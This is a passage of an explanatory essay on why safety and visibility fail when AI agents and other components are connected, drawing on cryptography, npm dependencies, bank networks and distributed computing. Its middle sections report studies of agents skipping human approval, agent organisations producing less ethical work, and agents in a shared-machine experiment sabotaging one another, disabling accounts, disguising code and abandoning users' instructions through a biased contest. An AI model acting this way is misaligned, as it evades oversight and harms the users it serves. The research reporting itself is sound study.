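Some security properties do not fail in this way. McLean found two related ones that survive even when components are connected in a loop. One is separability, under which secret and public activity do not affect each other. Mantel (2002) showed that combining components can even produce security properties that the components lack on their own. Engineers also have general methods for building a safe whole from parts, but these work only under certain conditions.

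*Insights into Composability from Lablet Research* describes assume-guarantee reasoning as a way to establish a global property from local ones that engineers can check separately. The maker of each part guarantees how the part will behave, as long as its surroundings behave as assumed. Suppose that ten agents each send at most 10 requests a second, provided that a server replies within two seconds. The server replies within two seconds, provided that it gets at most 100 requests a second. Both guarantees hold even though each depends on the other. Some part would have to be the first to break its guarantee, but until then every part's assumptions would have held, so every guarantee would still apply.

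An eleventh agent could bring the total to 110 requests a second, at which point the server's guarantee and the agents' guarantees would no longer apply. Somebody therefore has to write down the assumptions and check them whenever a new part joins, which is difficult if anyone can connect an agent without asking. Abadi and Lamport's version of the method, the best known, also covers only properties that an auditor can check from each run separately. McLean points out that this excludes the kind of secrecy that failed in the loop.

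Cryptographers had found protocols that were secure alone but not when two copies ran at once, so they wanted a guarantee that would hold whatever else was running. A familiar illustration is a beginner who plays two chess grandmasters at the same time by copying each one's moves to the other. Either game alone would reveal the beginner's lack of skill, but by playing both this way the beginner is sure to win one or draw both.

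*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) compares a protocol with an ideal version of its task, in which everyone hands their inputs to a perfectly trusted party, who computes the results and hands them back. The protocol is universally composable if an attacker can do no more damage to it than to the ideal version. The comparison includes an "environment" that stands for everything outside the protocol, including its users and other protocols, and that can exchange information with the attacker throughout the run. For every attacker on the real protocol, there must be a simulated attacker on the ideal version such that no environment can tell the two situations apart, except with negligible probability. A protocol that meets this condition stays secure when it runs alongside any number of copies of itself and of other protocols.

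The guarantee requires an exact description of the protocol and the ideal task, and often some trusted preparation. Canetti and Fischlin proved in *Universally Composable Commitments* that two parties with no such preparation cannot have a universally composable commitment, the digital version of a sealed envelope. *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation* (Canetti, Lindell and colleagues, 2002) gives general constructions for parties who share a reference string, which is data they all trust. The constructions also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

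Language-model agents do not currently meet these conditions. Nobody has an exact description of what a well-behaved agent does, and developers can only measure how often a model behaves as promised. If each of 20 agents behaves as promised in 99% of tasks and failures are independent, all 20 do so in only 82% of tasks. For 100 agents, the figure is 37%. Similar agents tend to fail on the same tasks, so fewer tasks would have any failure, but more agents would fail in each of those.

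The software around the agents can meet the conditions more easily. Agents could send messages through a universally composable protocol, and its guarantee would hold however they behaved, but it would cover only what the ideal service does. If an agent sent salary records to the agent that posts to the web page, even a perfectly secure channel would deliver them. To prevent the leak, the tool that reads the records could mark its output as private, and the posting tool could reject anything with that mark. The mark would have to apply to everything the first agent writes after reading the records, since an agent can put a salary in its own words.

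### Agents that stop waiting for approval

An agent may also keep a promise when alone but break it because of what it expects other agents to do. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, examined this for corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and switch it off. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, had studied a more limited set of two-player games, including one between a defender and an adversary.

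In the original game, from 2017, a single agent can act at once, wait for a person to approve or block the action, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how much the action is worth to the person. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is at least as good as acting, because the person will block only harmful actions. But if the person sometimes errs, an agent that is confident enough does better to act. Suppose the agent thinks that the action is worth μ on average, with standard deviation σ, and let β measure how error-prone the person is. For normally distributed beliefs, Agrawal and colleagues proved that the agent waits if

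|μ| ≤ σ²/2β.

With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5.

Their main example has two agents that each control one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager who oversees both. Each agent estimates that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48. If the other agent is switched off, each prefers to wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is worth 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two campaigns.

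When both agents are switched on, it is no longer stable for both to wait. The first agent expects 0.39 if both wait, but 0.41 if it launches at once. If it launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching too and only 0.03 from waiting. The only stable outcome in which neither agent chooses at random is that both launch without asking. The first then expects −0.10 and the second 0.10, compared with 0.39 and 0.40 if both had waited. Each agent launches because it expects the other's campaign to lose money, and a manager who makes mistakes might otherwise run only that campaign.

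The same rule explains the change. If the second agent is sure to launch, also launching the first campaign makes a difference of 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. The first agent expects this difference to be worth 0.384, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit falls from 0.5 to 0.16. Because 0.384 is above the new limit, the agent is now too confident to wait.

Corrigibility does compose when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so it cannot change which is best. But even a fixed bonus for acting together can stop corrigibility from composing. With the same σ and β, an agent that values its action at 0.4 waits when alone, but a bonus of 0.15 raises the value to 0.55, which is over the limit for waiting.

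In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave the example of two countries' AI systems in a cyber crisis. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. The systems could fail merely because they distrust each other.

These results are theoretical and apply to agents that calculate their best choice. Agrawal and colleagues did not test any language models. The agents choose at the same time, and they cannot communicate or revise their beliefs. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that communication or taking turns could make the problem better or worse. The advertising example also depends on the manager making mistakes, because neither agent could lose by waiting if the manager never erred.

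### Organisations that behave worse than one agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to a single language-model agent and to an organisation of agents that ran on the same model and had different roles and a common goal. In every task, a business goal conflicted with ethics.

Ten tasks were to write a consultant's proposal, such as one on how a regional bank could raise its profits. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In each organisation, agents acted as managers, specialists and interns and worked together by email. The single agent got a list of the same roles and had to imagine their discussion before writing its proposal. A language model then graded each proposal's ethics from 1 to 7, using a rubric based on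 Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave.

With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations, while the organisations did better on the business goals. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for organisations on a scale from 0 to 1.

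The other two tasks were to write software, and the researchers measured the results directly. One program had to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, and false stories in the collection tended to get more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. The organisations' programs recommended more misinformation and missed more cases of sepsis.

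The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers split the work into subtasks, and agents tended to drop any constraint that the manager had not written into their subtask. In the consultancy, agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but those that only searched the web or projected finances did not. Agents also failed to correct one another. Some ignored colleagues who objected and then left them out of later emails. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced way to rank articles approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

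The gap depended heavily on the model. The table shows how much lower the organisations scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings and was unchanged in the third. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, but this is weak evidence that organisations built from them are safe, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent and GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format. How the agents were organised mattered less than which model they used. Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and found that the gap did not depend strongly on the arrangement.

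The researchers chose tasks in which ethics and profit conflict, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary work. They claim only that there are realistic cases in which a model follows its developer's rules when it works alone but not when it works in an organisation. The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that developers can sometimes prevent this by training a better model. But nobody could have predicted from the single agents' scores that the gap would close on the sepsis task and remain on the news task.

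### Knowing the parts and the rules

Changing how agents behave in groups may take new training, but finding a dangerous combination of capabilities takes only a short calculation once someone has listed every part and every rule. Making that list is difficult because agents can write programs that connect two tools in a way nobody planned, and people can connect new parts without telling the auditor. Suppose the auditor of the two salary agents had computed the closure before anyone shared a folder, using a complete list of the company's own software. If an employee had already set the salary agent's private folder to copy to a public website, the auditor would still have declared the system safe, without making any mistake in the calculation.

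## Why does each participant see less of the system as more parts are connected?

The auditor who cleared the two salary agents did not know that an employee had set a private folder to copy to a public website. The agent that saved files in the folder could not have known either, because saving a file worked exactly as before. People can connect parts easily because they only need to know how to use each one, but this also means they may never learn how a part works or what else it is connected to.

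### What an interface conceals

Software designers deliberately hide how a part works. Parnas (1972) called this information hiding in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, which compared two ways of dividing up a small program. The program takes lines of text, repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, and lists all the resulting lines in alphabetical order.

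In the first version, each module (a separately written part) carried out one step, such as reading, shifting or sorting. The modules all worked directly on tables in the computer's memory, so every programmer had to know how the tables were laid out. In the second version, one module stored the lines, and the others could access them only through its interface, a few named functions such as one that returns a given character of a given word.

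If the programmers later decide to store one character in each memory location instead of four, they have to change every module in the first version, but only the module that stores the lines in the second. Parnas therefore recommended that each module hide a design decision that is difficult or that is likely to change, and that its interface reveal as little as possible about how the module works.

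Information hiding makes parts composable because a programmer can use a module without studying it or consulting its maker. It also limits how much of the system each programmer can see. In some versions of Parnas's program, the module that stored the lines used another module, which was "completely invisible to the rest of the system". Programmers who used the first module therefore relied on the second without any way to notice it. One hidden module does little harm in a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two, but in a larger system each hidden part may rely on hidden parts of its own.

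### Counting the parts out of view

Suppose that every part uses b others, that this continues for d layers, and that no two parts use the same one. The number of parts that a participant relies on is then

b + b² + … + b^d = b(b^d − 1)/(b − 1),

and the participant deals directly with only the first b. If every part uses four others and there are three layers, the total is 4 + 16 + 64 = 84, of which the participant sees 4.8%. If every part uses eight, the total is 8 + 64 + 512 = 584, and the visible share is 1.4%. The participant now sees twice as many parts as before, but the number out of view has risen from 80 to 576.

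Real systems have fewer distinct parts than this because many parts use the same popular ones. If all 16 parts in the second layer use the same four parts in the third, the total falls from 84 to 24 and the visible share rises to 17%. But not knowing about one of those four parts is more dangerous, because a fault in it now affects all 16 parts that use it, whereas without overlap it would have affected only one.

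Both effects appear in npm, a public registry of packages (reusable pieces of code) for the programming language JavaScript. A single command installs a package together with everything it relies on. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) mapped the links between all 676,539 packages in the registry in April 2018. Since 2011, the number of packages that an average package used directly had risen from 1.3 to 2.8. The number it relied on directly or indirectly had grown much faster, to about 80, so it used only 3.5% of them directly. Anyone who installed an average package was therefore also trusting code published by about 40 other people.

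The figure of 80 is rough. Each link joins a package to one that relies on it, so the average number of packages that a package relies on must equal the average number that rely on it. Zimmermann and colleagues make this point, yet they put the second average at about 230. If 230 is the better figure, the visible share was only 1.2%.

Many packages also relied, directly or indirectly, on the same few. Between 134,774 and 166,086 packages, or 20% to 25% of the registry, relied on each of the five most widely used. When a small utility called left-pad was removed in March 2016, a large share of all packages became unavailable because they relied on it. Code published from the accounts of 20 maintainers could have reached more than half of all packages.

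These distant packages could do real damage because JavaScript gave every package the full privileges of the program that used it. Code several layers down could typically read files and use the network. A package can also change owners without any change in how people use it. An attacker persuaded the maintainer of the event-stream package to grant publishing rights, then removed the maintainer and became its only owner. In the 2018 data, 5,466 packages relied on event-stream, and more than a thousand other packages each had at least that many relying on them.

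To test the claim about composability, we need to compare two systems that do the same job. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a pair that comes close. Express.js, a JavaScript framework for building websites, relied on 47 other packages, while the core of Spring, a Java framework, relied on ten. Reuse was much heavier in npm than in Java, so we would expect this difference if the claim is true. But this is only one pair, and the number of packages doesn't measure the amount of code. Many npm packages are only a few lines long, so the 47 that Express.js relied on may contain less code than Spring's ten.

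The researchers worked out the whole network, including the hidden packages, from information that npm publishes, without installing anything. A developer could have done the same for one program. However, the npm website did not show indirect dependencies, and the list of them could change, because installing the same package at different times might fetch different versions of the packages it relied on. The low visible share therefore shows what developers saw if they did not look further, not the most they could have found out. A list of dependencies would be harder to make for agents, which can start using new tools while running and need not record them in any public registry.

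Extra information does not always help. In *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), a survey of people who write npm packages, some respondents complained that security tools produced so many alerts that they struggled to pick out the real threats.

### Banks that know only their neighbours

People can usually ignore most of what they can't see, but *Fire Sales in a Model of Complexity* (Caballero and Simsek, 2013) explains how that can suddenly change. The paper describes a ring of banks, each of which has lent money to one neighbour and borrowed from the other. Each bank knows which bank owes it money, but not how the rest of the ring is arranged. Then one bank unexpectedly has to pay a large sum to an outsider, and all the others learn which bank it is.

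Suppose each of 100 banks has lent 2 units to its neighbour, and holds half a unit in cash and half a unit in assets that it can sell at a normal price of 1. Each bank can therefore raise 1 unit in an emergency, but one troubled bank has to pay 2.5 units.

If everyone knows the whole ring, the loss soon stops spreading. The troubled bank raises 1 unit and repays its lender 1.5 less than it owes. That lender also raises 1 unit and repays its own lender 0.5 less than it owes. The third bank can cover that amount and survives. Two banks fail and three sell their assets. The other 97 know that they are safe, so they are willing to buy those assets at the normal price.

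With only local knowledge, the troubled bank and its direct lender still know their own positions. Each of the other 98 knows only that it is neither of these two, so it can't rule out being the next to make a loss. Banks in the model prepare for the worst case they can't rule out, so all 98 sell their assets and hold on to cash, although only one of them was due to make a loss.

Nobody in the ring will now buy, so the price falls to whatever outsiders will pay. If that is 0.4, each bank can raise only 0.7 units, and the loss spreads to more banks. It falls from 2.5 to 1.8, then 1.1, then 0.4, which the fourth bank can cover. Three banks fail instead of two because the others took precautions against a failure that would probably not have reached them.

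The banks knew just as little before the shock. If the troubled bank had needed to pay 1.4 or less, its direct lender could have absorbed the rest even at the low price. The other 98 banks would have been safe, and the market would have behaved as if every bank knew the whole ring. For payments between 1.4 and 2, the market stays calm if the banks expect the price to hold and collapses if they expect it to fall. Above 2, it always collapses. A slightly larger shock can therefore raise the number of sellers from two to 100. Each bank's local view stays the same, but the bank has to understand more of the ring to know that it is safe.

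It is less clear that more connections make this worse. Caballero and Simsek compare the ring with a network in which most banks have lent to two others. The extra links divide the loss among more lenders, but each bank also has to check more balance sheets before it can be sure that it is safe. In their example these effects cancel exactly if a bank in either network knows the positions of the same number of other banks. The model supports the claim that a local view can cause a panic, but it gives no reason to think that adding links makes a panic more likely. According to a review of the field in *Information Loss in Scalar Monetary Aggregation*, other theorists have found that dense networks absorb small shocks and amplify large ones.

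The panic also depends on how cautious the banks are. If a bank weighed the probabilities instead, it would estimate a 1 in 98 chance of being the one that selling would save. It would then make sense to sell only if the bank valued survival nearly 100 times as much as the return it gave up. Caballero and Simsek accept that banks with ordinary preferences would panic only if they feared bankruptcy enough.

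Banks could in principle prevent the panic by pooling what they know. But a bank close to the trouble has a reason to lie about its position if other banks would avoid it once they knew. Agents that act for competing firms might have a similar reason to lie.

### Small errors that multiply

Stefano Battiston and four colleagues built a model in which even a regulator who knows the whole network of contracts, apart from small errors in the figures, can be badly wrong about the chance that all the banks fail. FINEXUS, a research centre at the University of Zurich, summarises the model in *PNAS Publication* (2016).

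*The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks* (Battiston, 2020) illustrates this with three banks. Let a be the chance that a bank fails because of its own losses, and b the higher chance that it fails when the banks that owe it money have failed. In a star, one bank has lent to the other two. In a chain, the first has lent to the second and the second to the third. A ring adds a loan from the third bank to the first. If the banks' own losses are independent, the chance that all three fail is a product of three factors, one for each bank.

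The value of b depends on how much lenders recover from a failed bank. Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.40, but an analyst underestimates how much lenders will recover and so puts b at 0.44, which is 10% too high.

| Network | Loans | Chance that all three fail | True value | Analyst's estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | a²b | 0.40% | 0.44% | 10% |
| Chain | 2 | ab² | 1.6% | 1.9% | 21% |
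| Ring | 3 | b³ | 6.4% | 8.5% | 33% |

The star and the chain have the same number of loans, but the error is twice as large in the chain, so the number of connections alone is a poor guide to how uncertain an estimate is. In a ring of ten banks, the same calculation would give an estimate about 2.6 times the true value.

In the ring, the same losses can also be consistent with two outcomes, one in which the banks bring one another down and one in which they survive. The formula b³ counts every case in which they could all fail, so it is the more pessimistic estimate.

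The errors compound this strongly only if they go in the same direction. If an analyst made a separate error of about 10% for each bank, some would be too high and others too low, so they would partly cancel, and the typical error for the ring of three would be about 17% instead of 33%. Errors caused by a single wrong assumption about every bank do not cancel. FINEXUS gives the example of 2008, when many banks held overvalued mortgage securities, so the creditors of a failed bank could recover much less than they had expected.

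FINEXUS describes the drawback of a complex network as "everybody knows less". It adds that the complexity would not matter if recovering money never involved unexpected losses, or if everyone could predict those losses exactly.

Errors in measuring reliability can multiply in the same way when agents depend on one another's work. If 100 agents are each 99% reliable and fail independently, they all succeed in only 37% of tasks. If each is 98% reliable, the figure falls to 13%. A developer whose tests of a single agent were off by one percentage point could therefore misjudge how often all 100 succeed by a factor of nearly three.

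### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents could see what others did but not why. It was based on behaviour the company had observed in real use. In each episode, three agents running on the same model had to convert the same Python program, which ran on a machine they shared, into different languages. Anthropic did not tell any agent about the other two. It ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

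Each agent would find that something kept undoing its work. It would see the same thing whether the cause was a saboteur or a colleague with contradictory instructions. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the rest, using increasingly aggressive self-copying programs. They shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised their own code as another agent's.

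Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups. An episode ended by force if an agent locked out the others, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to stop. The rest were never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly ended within two hours.

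Agents often reached a truce by working out that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then left messages, apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. But agents running on the Mythos models often locked out the others before making peace. More capable agents could therefore use force sooner, even if they were also better at ending the conflict.

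A truce was not always good for the users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language made the program perform best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. Two of the three users would then have got a program in the wrong language, chosen by a contest they had not agreed to.

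The agents lacked little information. Anyone who had read all three sets of instructions would have seen the conflict at once, and labelling each program with whose task it served might have been enough to reveal it. But Anthropic did not report a version in which the agents knew one another's instructions, so we cannot tell how much of the hostility came from their limited view. Full knowledge would not have removed the conflict, because the agents could not all carry out their instructions on the same program.

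Agents on every model began with the same local view, so the missing information also can't explain why outcomes varied so much between models. The agents differed in what they assumed about things they could not see, and in what they were prepared to do about it. At least some had administrator rights on the shared machine, without which they could have been just as suspicious but done much less damage.

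### When prices can replace knowledge of the whole

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that people can act well without knowing the state of the whole economy. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and firms use less tin. They don't need to know that a mine has closed, or which other firms need the tin more.

Prices could help agents in a similar way. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents flooded a shared queue with requests. If each request had carried a charge that rose with demand, an agent could have decided how often to ask by comparing the charge with the value of its job, without knowing anything about the other agents.

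Hayek accepts that each participant knows very little about the whole, but denies that this is a reason to expect bad decisions. He therefore disputes how much the claim about composability matters, not whether it is true. His argument also applies more to some purposes than to others. A firm can decide from the price how much tin to use, but it can't tell from the price whether its supplier will go bankrupt next month.

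Prices work well only if they include the risks that connections create. Stiglitz (2017), in *The Price of Complexity in Financial Networks*, argues that loans between firms make this harder. Suppose firm B has lent money to firm A and now wants to borrow from firm C. If A does not repay B, B may not be able to repay C. To set a fair interest rate, C has to know about A and any firms whose repayments A depends on. If these links are secret, C can only charge B the average rate for similar-looking firms. B can then form riskier links without paying a higher rate, so it has a reason to take too much risk.

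Stiglitz thinks links between firms matter less when they trade in markets that work well, and more when there are few suppliers with long-term contracts. A firm that buys tin from one of many sellers can switch if that seller fails, but an agent whose task depends on a tool with no substitute cannot. The price the agent pays for the tool may also not reflect the risk that something the tool depends on will break.

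Prices can also mislead the people who rely on them. In Caballero and Simsek's model, the price of the assets drops from 1 to 0.4 even though they will pay out as much as before. A bank that judged the assets by their price would wrongly conclude that they had become worse.

Stiglitz suggests that firms could trade through a clearing house, an institution that stands between the two sides of every trade. Except in extreme cases, a clearing house with enough capital absorbs the loss when one side fails, so the failure doesn't spread. Each firm then needs to know about the clearing house but not about everyone else's debts. Firms still see only their own part of the system, but failures they can't see are much less likely to harm them.

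### When an interface makes a system easier to understand

Engineers can reply that hiding details makes a large system comprehensible. Parnas listed the ability to study a system one module at a time as an expected benefit of modules. In the first version of the text program, nobody could understand the printing module without knowing something about the modules that read, shifted and sorted the lines. Parnas judged that the second version did not have this problem, but called the judgment subjective. On this view, somebody who deals with four parts out of 84 may understand the system better than somebody who has to read all 84.

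This is right as long as the interface covers everything that other people rely on and the part does what its interface specifies. Anyone who wants the tenth line in alphabetical order can get it from the sorting module, and nothing else about the module matters. But Parnas designed this module so that users could not detect whether it sorted all the lines once at the start or searched for the right line each time someone requested one.

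Both methods give the same answer, so a user who cares only about the answer can ignore the choice. The choice matters to whoever keeps the computer running, because if a thousand agents ask for lines at the same moment, a new search for each one could take far longer and overload the machine. Information hiding therefore reduces what people need to know about the properties an interface covers, but makes all other properties harder to discover.

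An npm package's interface specifies what its functions return, but not which files the package reads or who can publish the next version, and attackers have exploited these gaps. An agent's interface usually specifies even less. For example, a booking agent may accept requests in a fixed format, but the format does not determine what the agent will assume when someone leaves out the departure city.

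Parnas's two designs both specified what each module was responsible for, and how the modules would communicate, before anyone started to write them. If people can connect agents without consulting one another, nobody has to make these decisions for the whole system. Dividing a system into modules is not enough by itself. Parnas observed in 1972 that the programs people most often cited as problem systems were already highly modular.

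Parnas also distinguished information hiding from hierarchy, in which higher modules use lower ones but never the reverse. For example, the module that stores lines does not use the one that sorts them. A reader can therefore start with the bottom modules, which rely on no others, and work upwards. Agents that send messages in both directions have no bottom layer, and neither does a ring of banks. A researcher can still study such agents one at a time, but must make assumptions about how the others will respond, and those responses depend on the agent being studied.

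## Can anyone record the state of the whole system at one moment?

Even if the makers of every part let an investigator see everything inside it, the investigator would still have to collect information from many computers while the system kept changing. A report from one computer could be out of date by the time it arrived.

The problem appears even with two computers that each keep one bank account. Account A holds 100, account B holds 50, and A sends 10 to B. The total is always 150 if we count the 10 while it is in transit. An auditor who reads A before the transfer and B after it gets 100 + 60 = 160. An auditor who reads A after the money has left and B before it arrives gets 90 + 50 = 140. Each balance is correct when the auditor reads it, but the first total counts the 10 twice and the second leaves it out.

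### Events with no definite order

*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) explains why computers that communicate by messages have no shared present. Lamport defined what it means for one event to happen before another without mentioning time:

- Events on one computer happen in the order in which that computer carries them out.
- The sending of a message happens before its receipt.
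- If a happens before b, and b before c, then a happens before c.

Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other. Suppose A pays a fee while B adds interest, and no message connects the two events. Then neither can have affected the other, and nothing inside the system determines which came first. Lamport compares this to special relativity, which also orders events by whether a signal could pass between them.

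Computers can number events in a way that respects this order. Each computer keeps a counter that rises with every event, and each message carries its sender's count. If B's counter is at 3 when a message numbered 8 arrives, B sets its counter to 9. Every effect then has a higher number than its cause. But an event numbered 5 need not have influenced an event numbered 8, because the two may be concurrent.

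A vector clock can tell these cases apart. Each computer keeps a list with one counter for every computer in the system, and sends the whole list with each message. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), the receiver raises its own counter by one and, for every other computer, keeps the higher of its existing count and the one in the message. With 1,000 agents, every message would carry 1,000 numbers, and the list would grow whenever someone connected another agent. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) applies the method to language-model agents, whose messages all carry these lists.

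### Taking a consistent snapshot

An auditor can get the right total without stopping the system. Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, which is too wide for one picture. Several photographers have to take pictures at slightly different moments and combine them into one that makes sense. Their algorithm uses a special message called a marker:

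1. Any computer can start. It records its own state, then sends a marker to every computer it can send messages to, before it sends them anything else.
2. When a computer receives its first marker, it records its own state and notes that no messages were in transit on that channel. It then sends out markers in the same way.
3. On each of its other incoming channels, a computer lists the messages that arrive after it has recorded its state and before the marker on that channel. These messages count as in transit.
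4. Once markers have arrived on every channel, the computers pool what they have recorded.

If B starts a snapshot while the 10 from A is on its way, B records 50 and sends a marker to A. When the marker arrives, A records 90 and sends a marker back. The 10 left A before this marker did, so it reaches B first, and B records it as in transit. The recorded total is 50 + 90 + 10 = 150.

The system may never have been in the recorded state. This time A starts. It records 100, sends a marker, and then sends the 10. Before the marker reaches B, B sends 5 to A. B then receives the marker, records 45 and sends a marker back, and A records the 5 as in transit. The snapshot shows 100 in A, 45 in B and 5 in transit, which again adds up to 150. But if A sent its 10 before B sent its 5, A's balance had already fallen to 90 by the time B's fell to 45.

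The two payments were concurrent, however, so they could have happened in the opposite order without any difference to either computer. In that case, the system would have passed through the recorded state. Chandy and Lamport proved that the system could always have reached the recorded state from the state in which the snapshot began, and then gone on to the state in which the snapshot ended.

The snapshot is enough to detect a stable property, meaning one that stays true once it becomes true. For example, if three agents are each waiting for the next to finish, they will wait until somebody intervenes. If this deadlock appears in the snapshot, it still exists when the snapshot ends. If it doesn't appear, it did not exist when the snapshot began, though it may have formed since. The guarantee does not cover temporary conditions. The snapshot may miss a queue that overloads for a second,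 and it may combine balances that never existed at the same time.

The algorithm also needs channels that lose nothing and deliver messages in order. If a marker overtook the 10 on its way to B, B would record 50 and an empty channel, and the total would be 140 again. Every computer has to follow the rules, and every channel has to carry markers. If two agents also exchange notes through a shared file, the snapshot leaves out that channel. Letting people connect parts freely can therefore make the state of the whole system harder to record, because some parts may not support snapshots. This need not happen if the common format that makes parts easy to connect also includes markers.

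### What everyone knows that everyone knows

A snapshot lets one participant learn a fact that had been spread among many. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know that fact. The four agents choosing between Ann and Ben had distributed knowledge that Ben was better, although no single agent knew it.

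Acting together can require common knowledge, which is a much stronger condition. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The computer scientist Jim Gray illustrated the need for it in 1978 with the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camped on opposite hills will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, that general's army will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too.

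General A sends the message "attack at dawn" to General B, who receives it. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so B sends a confirmation. When that arrives, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that the confirmation got through. Each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, and the generals need all the levels.

No exchange of messages can solve the problem. If one could, there would be a smallest number of delivered messages after which both generals would attack. If that number is above zero, the sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. One fewer message would then be enough, so the number was not the smallest. The number can't be zero either, because without any messages the generals have no plan to attack. They will therefore never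 attack, even if every messenger gets through.

The proof assumes that any message may be lost. Halpern and Moses showed that in such a system a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages. The same is true if every message eventually arrives but there is no limit on the delay.

Even a firm limit on delivery time may not be enough. Suppose a message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and both sides know this. The sender has to wait one second to be sure the receiver has the message. The receiver can't tell how long the message took, so it doesn't know when the sender's wait began. Halpern and Moses found that each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second, so the two never reach common knowledge. The cause is uncertainty about the delay, since they would reach common knowledge after one second if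 delivery always took exactly that long.

### How hard it is to plan with partial views

Agents that cannot learn the total state have to act on their local views. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied how hard it is to find the best plan for one agent acting over a series of steps, where each action changes the state with a given probability and earns a reward. If the agent always sees the state, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

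If the agent sees only part of the state and the number of steps is limited, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The known methods for such problems can take exponential time.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) considers two or more agents that share one reward but make separate observations. Finding their best joint plan is NEXP-complete when the plan covers fewer steps than there are states. A problem is in NEXP if a computer could check a suitable proof of a "yes" answer in exponential time. The hardest such problems, called NEXP-complete, cannot be solved in polynomial time and probably take more than exponential time. The result holds even if the agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state, which means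 the group has distributed knowledge of the whole state at every step.

A small example suggests why. An agent chooses between two actions ten times, seeing one of two signals before each choice. With a single agent, a planner can work backwards from the last choice, finding the best action for each of the 699,050 possible histories of signals and actions. With two agents, the best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on signals the first has not seen. The planner therefore can't settle each history separately and may have to compare complete plans. A plan gives an action for each of the 2,046 possible sequences of signals, so each agent has 2^2046 possible plans, and the number of pairs of plans has 1,232 digits. Good methods can often skip most of these pairs, but no method can do so quickly in every case.

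These results cover only the worst case of finding the best plan, so they do not show that ordinary tasks are this hard. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies types of problem that range in difficulty from NEXP down to polynomial time. The easier ones include some where each agent works towards a goal in its own part of the world. Agents can also coordinate without finding the best plan, as those in the naming game did when they agreed on a word by repeating whatever had worked. The results assume a common goal and a planner who knows all the probabilities, and neither assumption fits a population of agents that work for different people.

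According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), agents can remove the extra difficulty by making all their observations public, which leaves only the single-agent problem. But sharing every observation at every step takes time and capacity. Goldman and Zilberstein found that communication did not reduce the worst-case difficulty of any type of problem they studied, perhaps because the planner must then also work out which messages are worth sending.

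### What a log of agents leaves out

Chandy and Lamport assume that each computer can record its own state. This is harder for an agent that runs on a language model. Its state includes its context, its files, the programs it has started, and any hidden reasoning that the model is still using or that the software keeps for a later step. The operator may have no access to some of this, especially if another company runs the model.

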